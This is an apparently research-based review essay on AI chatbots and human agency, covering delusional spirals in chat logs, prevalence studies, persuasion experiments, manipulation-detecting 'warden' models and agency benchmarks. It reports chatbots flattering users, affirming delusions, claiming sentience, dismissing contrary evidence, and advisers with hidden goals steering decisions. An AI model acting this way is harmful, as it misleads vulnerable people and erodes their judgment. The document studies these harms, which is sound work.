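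The people who reported the largest gains often had the least support elsewhere. Angela, an American with several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' rating model might have flagged her conversations for dependence and vulnerability. Neither a rating nor her gratitude can establish whether she actually gained agency. That depends partly on whether her account of the partner and the manager was accurate, and whether she would have made the same choices with a friend's help.

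Confidence also affected how people used AI. Teddy, a salesman who trusted his own judgement, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for the wasted time. She described being in a bubble where she believed whatever ChatGPT produced was "so much better than what I can do".

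## Delusions that develop in long conversations with AI

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps regardless of the evidence against it. Some people have developed delusions during weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot, and others who already had delusions have become more certain of them.

### How a spiral develops

A 26-year-old woman who had worked on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoped that a chatbot could bring back her dead brother in digital form. López González writes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that she had been going without sleep, and that the chatbot told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something". She came to believe she was in contact with her brother. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), the doctors who published her case, report that she had never had psychosis or mania.

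Delusional spirals often start with a hope or a tentative idea. The chatbot affirms it, so the user returns to it with more confidence, and the chatbot then adds ideas of its own. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) describes a user who asked for mind-blowing insights into mind and reality. The chatbot invented a framework for physics called "Stillness Wave Theory" and helped the user develop it. Other spirals begin as fiction that the user gradually comes to treat as real.

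As the conversations take up more of the day, users may see less of the people who could raise doubts, and may take any doubts they do hear back to the chatbot. Another user in the same study showed a chatbot articles and acquaintances' comments that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the material and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. Once someone treats disagreement as part of a threat, the belief becomes very hard to correct.

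People can also withdraw from others before delusions develop. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About 84 per cent of the reports by relatives, partners and friends mentioned isolation, compared with 31 per cent of those by the affected people. But companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some of the affected people were probably lonely before they started.

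### The chat logs of 19 users

A study led by Jared Moore of Stanford University is the most detailed account of what people and chatbots write during a delusional spiral. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as declaring love or claiming to be conscious, and used a language model to apply them to every message.

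More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, a broad category that includes restating what the user has just said, as good listeners also do. It is more telling that 37.5 per cent attributed grand significance to users or their ideas and 21.2 per cent claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. These percentages are probably too high, because in a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, the model found a match with the code it was testing in 49, while the majority of human raters found one in only 25.

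After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, they continued for more than 50% longer, according to the paper's text, although Moore told Futurism that they lasted about twice as long in both cases. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to send or elicit them. When users expressed romantic interest, chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages.

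Moore and his co-authors chose people who had reported harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Their study therefore can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, or whether the chatbots flattered the 19 users more than they flattered other users. GPT-4o may have told many other people that their ideas were historic without any of them becoming deluded. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same codes to the logs of people who used the same model just as heavily and stayed well. The sample is also uneven, since one person's conversations supplied 31 per cent of the messages.

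### Why clinicians avoid the term "AI psychosis"

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, also led a review that *The Lancet Psychiatry* published in March 2026. No clinical reports had been published when he began, so he analysed 20 media reports. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, he distinguishes grandiose, romantic and paranoid delusions, and thinks chatbots' excessive approval feeds the grandiose kind most. In many of the cases, the chatbot used mystical language and suggested the user had special spiritual importance.

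Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* quotes the review's conclusion that AI "might validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis. The review leaves open whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone without that vulnerability. Twenty news stories could hardly answer that question, because journalists choose striking cases and often don't know a person's medical history.

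Besides delusions, psychosis can involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking, but Morrin found no evidence linking chatbots to either of these. He therefore prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", which names only the reported symptom. The word "associated" also avoids saying that AI caused the delusions.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, objects to the term "AI psychosis" for a different reason. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says that people apply it whenever AI is involved at all, which obscures the cases where AI may really have induced psychosis. He and two colleagues distinguish four roles that AI can play: a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author that helps build the delusion in conversation, or merely the object of the delusion.

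### How common the cases are

The best available figure comes from *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and the other 17 had used AI with neutral effects.

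Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the 28 patients made up 0.013 per cent, or about 1 in 7,700, of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. This rate doesn't measure the risk to chatbot users, because many of the 215,712 may never have used a chatbot. The search also missed people who never sought care and patients whose doctors didn't ask about AI.

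Of the 28 patients with a record of using AI, 17 (61 per cent) were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of the patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. The raters classed AI as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases and as the object of the delusion in six, so the higher share of first episodes doesn't mean that the chatbot usually started the illness. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) reports that AI was classed as a catalyst in three of the other cases and as a co-author in one.

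Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they badly want answers about what is happening to them. But the patients with AI psychosis were also younger than the others, and younger people may simply use chatbots more.

Other evidence also suggests that cases are rare among psychiatric patients. Torous expected a wave of them after the press coverage, but it never reached his clinic. According to PsyPost, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard led a Danish search of thousands of patients' records. Moore and colleagues report that the search found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed, and not all of that harm involved delusions.

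Nobody has measured how common these delusions are in the general population. *Playing with the dials of belief* presumes that cases are infrequent but notes that there are no epidemiological studies. The earlier estimate that 1 Claude conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs doesn't show how common delusions are, because it counts conversations rather than people and most false beliefs aren't delusions. Even a very low rate could affect many people. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, so 9,000 people would be affected if 1 in 100,000 users developed a delusion.

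### Vulnerability, flattery, availability or drift

On one view, these people were already prone to delusions and the chatbot only supplied the content. Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) that people with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed a machine was influencing them, and later patients thought the television was talking to them. The 18 amplifier cases at Vanderbilt also support this view.

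It is unclear whether only vulnerable people are at risk of these delusions. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 5.9 per cent mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but this may understate the true share because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who reported for themselves, 8 per cent had a psychotic disorder and 55 per cent had some psychiatric diagnosis. Vulnerability can also stay hidden until a first episode, so anyone who becomes deluded can be called vulnerable afterwards. Even if only vulnerable people are at risk, some of them might have stayed well without the chatbot.

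Another explanation is sycophancy, since a chatbot, unlike television, can agree with a particular person. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose in *Characterizing the spiral* that three features of chatbots combine: they mirror the user's language, tailor content to the user, and validate ideas without testing them against reality.

Even a chatbot that flattered nobody could do harm by being constantly available, since it will keep talking all night after friends have gone to bed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists lost sleep and social withdrawal among the stresses that chatbot use may add in people vulnerable to psychosis. Torous says that people who develop symptoms have often stayed up all night and isolated themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

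Researchers at the universities of Copenhagen and Exeter, including the philosopher Lucy Osler, suggest that people can undergo "existential drift", in which their experience of reality itself changes before they form any particular delusion. People ordinarily keep their sense of what is real by living among others who see things differently and say so. A chatbot seems to be another such person but mostly reflects the user's own outlook, so users can feel that they still share a world with others while their own becomes increasingly private. A specific delusion could then develop because it already seems plausible in that private world. The idea explains why correcting one belief may achieve little, but it will be hard to test until researchers can measure drift separately from the beliefs it is supposed to produce.

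### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 users' logs to test whether the chatbots merely echoed delusions or also strengthened them. Their statistical model has one running total for the user's delusional messages and another for the chatbot's. Each delusional message adds to its sender's total, and both totals decay with every turn. The log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion are a baseline plus a weighted sum of the two totals. A matching equation applies to the chatbot's next message.

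The table shows how many turns each kind of influence took to fall by half and its average effect on the odds of a delusional message. The effects are converted here from log-odds.

| Influence | Turns to fall by half | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |

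A delusional message from the user had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded quickly. Delusions persisted mostly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier messages. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, the model fitted the chat logs significantly worse. This suggests that the chatbots did more than echo their users.

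In the model, the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next ones, but this doesn't prove that the chatbots made people more deluded, because something outside the chat could drive both. For example, a user who hasn't slept for two days might become steadily more delusional whatever the chatbot writes, while the chatbot follows along. Mehta and his co-authors accept this limit and say that the best test, an experiment that manipulates the chatbot's behaviour, would be unethical.

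### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Giving people a chatbot designed to encourage delusions would be unethical, but a company could test changes that should only lower the risk. It could randomly give some users a less flattering version of its chatbot, give others a version that is unavailable at night, and leave the rest with the ordinary one. Compared with the ordinary version, the less flattering one should lead to fewer delusions if flattery matters, and the one unavailable at night should do so if lost sleep matters. If neither group did better, existing vulnerability would look more important. Cases are rare, so the trial would need very many users, and the company would also need a way to learn who later became ill.

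Changes that companies have already made offer weaker evidence. In the reports to the Human Line Project, harm most often began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But chatbot use was also growing, and the group only began collecting reports in August 2025, when people's memories of that summer were fresh.

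Researchers could test existential drift by following heavy users for a year and asking them every week about particular beliefs, how real and familiar the world feels, and whether they still talk ideas over with other people. If drift comes first, their answers about how the world feels should change before they adopt any false beliefs. Including people at known risk of psychosis, both those who use chatbots and those who don't, would help show how much chatbot use adds to the risk.

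Simulations avoid the ethical problem but can't replace such studies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from Reddit posts and found that the simulated users' delusional language escalated much less when the AI adapted its replies to signs of delusion. Whether real people would respond the same way is unknown.

### Whether newer models interrupt a spiral

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 passages from 18 users' real conversations to newer models. At each point, the model saw the original conversation so far and wrote the next reply. Another model then judged whether the reply showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

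| | Replies with delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |

The original figure is high because the researchers selected passages that showed harmful behaviour. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, and GPT-5.4, since superseded, did much better than both. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 per cent in the original conversations. But larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, and more reasoning before a reply made little difference, so ability alone doesn't seem to make a model safer. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* similarly reports that GPT-5 responded better than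 the free version of ChatGPT, but that all three versions tested often responded inappropriately.

Models responded less safely in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 per cent of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 per cent. A short safety test can therefore miss the conditions in which delusional spirals develop.

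The replays show that some newer models are less likely to join in a delusion, but they couldn't test whether these models can end one, because the users' messages stayed the same whatever the model said. Contradicting a delusion outright often fails, so a model might refuse to endorse the belief and still lose the user to a more agreeable chatbot.

### Implications for superintelligence

The models in these cases were well short of superintelligence. One user concluded that they had found a way to see into the future after a chatbot gave them false information about physics. If chatbots did contribute to such delusions, it took only warmth, persistence and a readiness to agree, not superior reasoning. A superintelligence that behaved the same way could do the same harm, and might do more if it deliberately tried to persuade people.

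Greater ability could also help. A superintelligence might notice the first signs of a spiral before the user's family did, and know how to raise doubts without driving the person away. The results for GPT-5.4 are some evidence that developers can train models to behave better. But the system would also have to put the user's health ahead of the user's approval, and the two can conflict. In the Claude study described earlier, people who had adopted false beliefs rated those conversations above average.

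More capable AI also makes some delusions harder to recognise. One of the 19 users believed that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot compared them to geniuses. Until recently, a doctor could treat such a claim as a warning sign. Now that AI helps people make real discoveries in mathematics, the claim might be true, but a proof-checking program could test it. If a man claims that a superintelligence has shown him what his family is hiding, his doctor would have no such test, and could no longer dismiss the claim by saying that a machine couldn't have worked that out.

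## Whether a superintelligent system would have stronger effects

Nobody can yet measure how a superintelligent system affects the people who talk to it. There are arguments that it would influence them more than today's chatbots do, and persuasion experiments can test some of the premises.

### Values that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures to recognise what new pictures show. It does well on pictures like those it learned from but often fails on unfamiliar ones. Someone searching for its weak points can also find adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the program mistake one object for another.

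In 2018, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that human values may have the same weakness. His argument runs as follows:

1. People's values formed in a narrow range of circumstances and give sensible answers mainly within it.
2. Outside that range, the answers may be close to random, and a search for whatever appeals to people most will tend to find cases where they go wrong.
3. A very capable AI would often take people outside that range, even while trying to help them.
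4. Therefore, such an AI could corrupt people's values by accident.

Only the third premise depends on superintelligence. Dai imagines an AI that gives people power faster than they can develop morally, or invents entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. An AI that tries to discover what someone most wants may in effect be searching for adversarial examples. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because the person asked for its honest view.

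One objection is that people, unlike image classifiers, can check an intuition by reasoning step by step and notice when the two disagree. This kind of reasoning has worked well in modern conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that this safeguard often works between people. But intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, and he points to cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human persuasion has already overcome both.

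A more philosophical objection is that values can't be wrong by their own standard, so if a woman in a strange new situation prefers one outcome, her preference can't be mistaken. The definition of value corruption used here avoids this problem because it compares her new values with those she would accept if she could reflect undisturbed, though it assumes that such reflection would lead to a fairly stable answer. Dai's argument is an analogy, so it gives a reason to look for such failures in people but doesn't show how common they are.

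### Changing what people want

Mitelut and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a premise about training. They expect systems that aim to satisfy people's intentions to change those intentions instead, partly because predicting how an action will affect everyone's future choices takes a great deal of computation, and people with simpler, more predictable aims are easier to satisfy.

Mitelut and colleagues think people might not notice that they are losing agency, because they can still feel it as soon as they choose a goal, before seeing any result. They assume, usually correctly, that their thoughts are their own. People also prefer actions with an immediate effect, and sometimes choose the option they can control over a better one. A system could therefore offer quick, visible results that keep users feeling in charge while their real options shrink.

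Their simulation shows how options could disappear. A simulated person chooses among four options 10,000 times. In the simplest version, the options pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each is worth an average of one point per choice. An AI that sees only the results still ranks the 10-point option best more often (31 per cent of the time) than the 100-point option (18 per cent).

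In a second version, random outside influences raise or lower how much the person values each option, but the person still chooses all four about equally often. The researchers then add an adviser that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to the person. This effect is only a two-hundredth of the size of the random influences, but one option eventually crowds out the others.

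Such a small nudge matters because it accumulates, while random pushes mostly cancel out. If each random push moves a value up or down by 1, then 10,000 pushes typically leave a net change of about 100. Over the same 10,000 pushes, a nudge of 0.005 that always favours the same option adds up to 50. Each nudge also makes the adviser more likely to recommend that option again.

The simulation assumes that nudges accumulate, and that the person never gets bored, grows suspicious or asks anyone else for advice. The options are equally good, so the person has no reason to resist losing three of them. When the adviser knew only the person's starting values, the person's choices still narrowed, but less. A fixed limit on how far the adviser could shift any value preserved the choices better.

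The adviser in this simulation is a very simple learning program, so the result supports a worry about repeated advice from any system but provides little evidence about superintelligence in particular. Greater ability would matter if it made each nudge stronger or let the adviser influence more of a person's life.

Mitelut and colleagues propose a different objective for such systems. A system would choose the action with the highest sum of the approval it expects from the person and the value of the goals that people could still pursue afterwards. The penalty for losing a goal could be so large that no gain in approval would offset it. They admit that calculating this for everyone an action affects would be intractable, and suggest checking actions against basic human rights as a practical start.

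### Choosing the most persuasive reply

A system can influence people without planning to if something selects its replies for their effect. As an illustration, suppose a man asks an assistant about a house he might buy. The effects of the possible replies on his opinion of the house follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale. The assistant drafts several replies and sends the one that will raise his opinion most.

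| Replies drafted | Best reply, in standard deviations above average | Expected shift in his opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 9.7 points |

Now suppose the assistant sends the reply that the man will rate highest, without trying to persuade him to buy the house. He already likes the house, so he tends to give higher ratings to replies that praise it. If ratings and shifts in opinion have a correlation of 0.3, the expected shift is 0.3 times the figure in the table. The best-rated of a million replies would raise his opinion of the house by about 2.9 points.

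Each extra draft adds less than the one before. Drafting 100 replies instead of 10 adds 1.9 points, but a thousandfold increase, from 1,000 to a million, adds only 3.2. This depends on the bell curve, in which extreme replies are very rare. If a few unusual replies had enormous effects, a longer search would add more. A superintelligence might also write better replies, not just more of them, which would shift the whole curve.

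In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection on real people. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest score. On a 100-point scale, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial models. The researchers suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, which corresponds to a smaller standard deviation in the illustration.

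### What makes AI persuasive

The selection test was part of the largest study of AI persuasion to date, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking, for nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to change their minds. The effect was often around 10 points, and the table shows how much various changes added to it.

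| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in basic training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. If the trend continued, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computation. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies train in different ways. The training that companies add after the basic stage mattered more than size, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

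Personal data had a surprisingly small effect, but the models had only a few facts about each person, such as their age, party and reasons for an opinion. People often fear that AI will persuade them by exploiting what it knows about them, and a system that had talked to someone every day for years would know far more.

The number of factual claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

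Talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model wrote. This is some of the most direct evidence that open-ended contact gives an AI more influence than a fixed text does.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Instructions to rely on information made some models more persuasive and others less. GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points when it was simply told to persuade, but by only 11 when it was told to use information.

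They also found a stable ranking, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. Grok 4 was among the strongest models on a hard test of expert knowledge, so persuasiveness doesn't simply follow general ability. However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that found a strong positive correlation between persuasiveness and general ability. In that experiment, weaker models often left people more attached to their original view.

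AI can already persuade better than very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus, AI also raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers from a British firm.

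This advantage came mainly from speed and volume. AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI found arguments people couldn't have thought of, an ability that many fears about superintelligence are based on.

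Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. In the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor model of daily contact, because a regular adviser could repeat its case before the effect wore off.

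### A limit set by the listener

There may be a limit to how far people are willing to be persuaded, however able the speaker. Influential theories of communication hold that this limit is a hard one, and the small gains from larger models fit that view. AI has already passed the best human persuaders, so any limit lies above their level, but its lead over the debaters was under five points.

There are two reasons not to rely on such a limit. First, the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who initially disagreed, far more than the average effect. Second, their experiments dealt with familiar political issues, on which many people already have opinions. AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. A superintelligence could raise subjects that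 nobody knows much about, where existing opinions would be less of an obstacle to persuasion.

### Learning to distrust

People might also learn to discount a system that misleads them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and discussed five of them with an AI that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time.

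When people weren't shown whether the AI had been right, the one that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that had always been right. Trust started high and fell only when people saw proof of errors, and such proof is often unavailable for advice on how to live.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* provides evidence that general warnings offer only limited protection.

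That 2026 paper tested warnings on 2,610 people who talked with a flattering AI. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the AI, but not their feeling that it understood and cared about them.

More specific warnings can work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that people changed their beliefs less when an interface pointed out an AI's manipulative tactics. But interacting with a manipulative AI also lowered people's trust in AI in general, whether or not they had seen the warnings. Someone who distrusted every AI system because of one bad one would miss good advice.

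### Using one AI to check another

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. For example, an attacker's AI could draft 1,000 messages and send a woman the one it predicts will mislead her most. An equally capable AI working for her could predict the message's effect, then block it or explain the error. If Christiano is right, greater ability helps both attack and defence, and the danger arises when the attacker's AI is more capable than the defender's.

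Her AI has one disadvantage, because it never sees the 999 drafts that the attacker rejected. It can tell that the message favours a certain conclusion, but an honest person might have written the same message. Christiano expects a manipulator to become distinguishable from an honest person over time, because the manipulator's errors will keep favouring the same side.

Dai doubts that this would work for moral and philosophical questions. Nobody has a reliable method for telling good philosophical arguments from bad ones, so the woman and her AI might not recognise the errors. He also thinks attackers have an easier task to learn, because they can check whether the target has adopted the belief they wanted, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

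In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such a defender with 120 people, who made decisions like which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. An AI adviser with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, this fell to 30.4 per cent. The second AI couldn't block anything, and it was a weaker model than the adviser.

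This is encouraging, but the two models were only a generation apart, and the gap between today's models and a superintelligence could be far wider. When the adviser was honest, the defender's warnings reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the defender too often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user, which is the difficulty Dai describes.

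### When changing someone's mind is legitimate

The hardest objection is that good advice is supposed to change minds. If a superintelligence knows more than anyone else, people who talk to it should change many of their beliefs, and perhaps some of their values. A large effect could therefore mean that contact is good for them, so nobody can judge the danger from the size of the effect alone.

However, an AI that is good at persuading people can lead them towards false beliefs as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4o. A version without the usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard version had similar effects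 in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments more highly than those who heard the case against it.

Several tests could help distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Suppose a nurse asks a superintelligent system whether to leave her hospital and become a teacher, and then decides to leave.

Wachowiak and colleagues adopt the common distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases. If the system lied to the nurse about teachers' pay, it manipulated her. But it could also mislead her by choosing which true facts to mention. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. Misleading statements are also hard to identify.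 Jones and colleagues asked people to find various features in transcripts, and people agreed least about which statements were misleading.

One test of a persuasive method is whether it works equally well for falsehoods. If it could convince anyone of anything, being convinced by it is no evidence that a belief is true. GPT-4o came close to failing this test when it was free to lie. When told to be accurate, it did better, lowering belief in conspiracies by 11.0 points when it argued against them and raising belief by only 4.6 when it argued for them. In the nurse's case, researchers could ask the system to argue for staying and see whether similar people were equally convinced. The test measures how a method performs across many conversations, so it can't show whether the advice to her was sound.

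Disclosure does not always weaken an AI's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a label saying the content was AI-generated. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. By contrast, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracies about equally well whether or not people knew it would try to persuade them. The first chatbot's order to hide its aim may explain the difference.

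People have good reason to suspect a system that hides its purpose, but a system can also give bad advice after disclosing its purpose. It might sincerely tell the nurse that it wants her to be happy and still be wrong about what would make her happy. People can also overreact to a disclosure and reject sound arguments.

To test whether she endorses the change, the nurse could take a month away from the system, hear the best case for staying from someone else, and then decide again. Something similar worked for beliefs in the conspiracy experiment. After an AI corrected its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But a conversation about values may have no false claims to correct. If the system changed what she cares about, she might approve of the change because of her new values, and it is unclear whether her earlier or later self should decide.

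A superintelligence might pass all these tests in a single conversation and still steer a nurse's decision, for instance by choosing which true facts to mention first. A pattern across many conversations would be harder to hide. If the system advised thousands of nurses with different aims and nearly all of them left their hospitals, investigators would have reason to look closer. They would still have to rule out that leaving was the right choice for most of the nurses.

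### Which effects would grow

A superintelligent system would probably strengthen the effects that depend on people being unable to match or check it, such as lost confidence, deference to mistakes they can't catch, and corruption of their values in unfamiliar situations. Its persuasiveness in short conversations might grow more slowly, judging by how modestly persuasiveness has increased with model size.

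Other effects depend more on how a system behaves. Jones and colleagues found that AI was more likely to win people over when it flattered them early in the conversation, although they couldn't prove that the flattery was the cause. In delusional spirals, chatbots have also agreed with users and claimed to be sentient. Training can make such behaviour more or less common. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. A superintelligence could therefore be safer than today's chatbots in this respect, or less safe if its developers rewarded it for pleasing users.

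How long someone uses a system matters most where small effects add up. One conversation about politics has little effect ten months later, but daily advice could gradually narrow someone's choices, weaken skills they no longer practise or deepen their attachment to the system. A fairly simple assistant that a person uses every day might change them more than a superintelligence they consult once. Greater ability could also lead to more use, because people would have more reason to return to a system that gave them better answers.

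## Kinds of indirect interface and how they work

Each way of reaching a superintelligent system blocks only some of the four routes described at the start, which are being outperformed, being influenced, delegating judgement, and mistaking the machine's traits or ideas for one's own. The table lists the main options, roughly from most to least direct.

| Arrangement | What reaches the person |
|---|---|
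| Conversation with a system trained to support agency | Everything the system composes |
| Review by a person or a weaker AI | Answers that the reviewer has approved, annotated or rewritten |
| Limit on message size | One of a limited number of possible messages |
| Checkable output | A result, and a separate program's verdict on it |
| Narrow service | The product of one task, such as a route or a translation |

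### Training the system to support agency

Developers could let people keep talking to the system directly and train it to protect their agency. If the training worked well enough, people would have much less need for an indirect interface.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, measured how much 25 language models supported agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. For each of six behaviours, they had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 messages from simulated users and kept 500 after filtering for quality and variety. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply by deducting points from ten. For example, a model that was supposed to help a student think lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

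| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Results by developer or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1: 62–81%; 12 older models: below 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 52.0%, Anthropic 25.1% |
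| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
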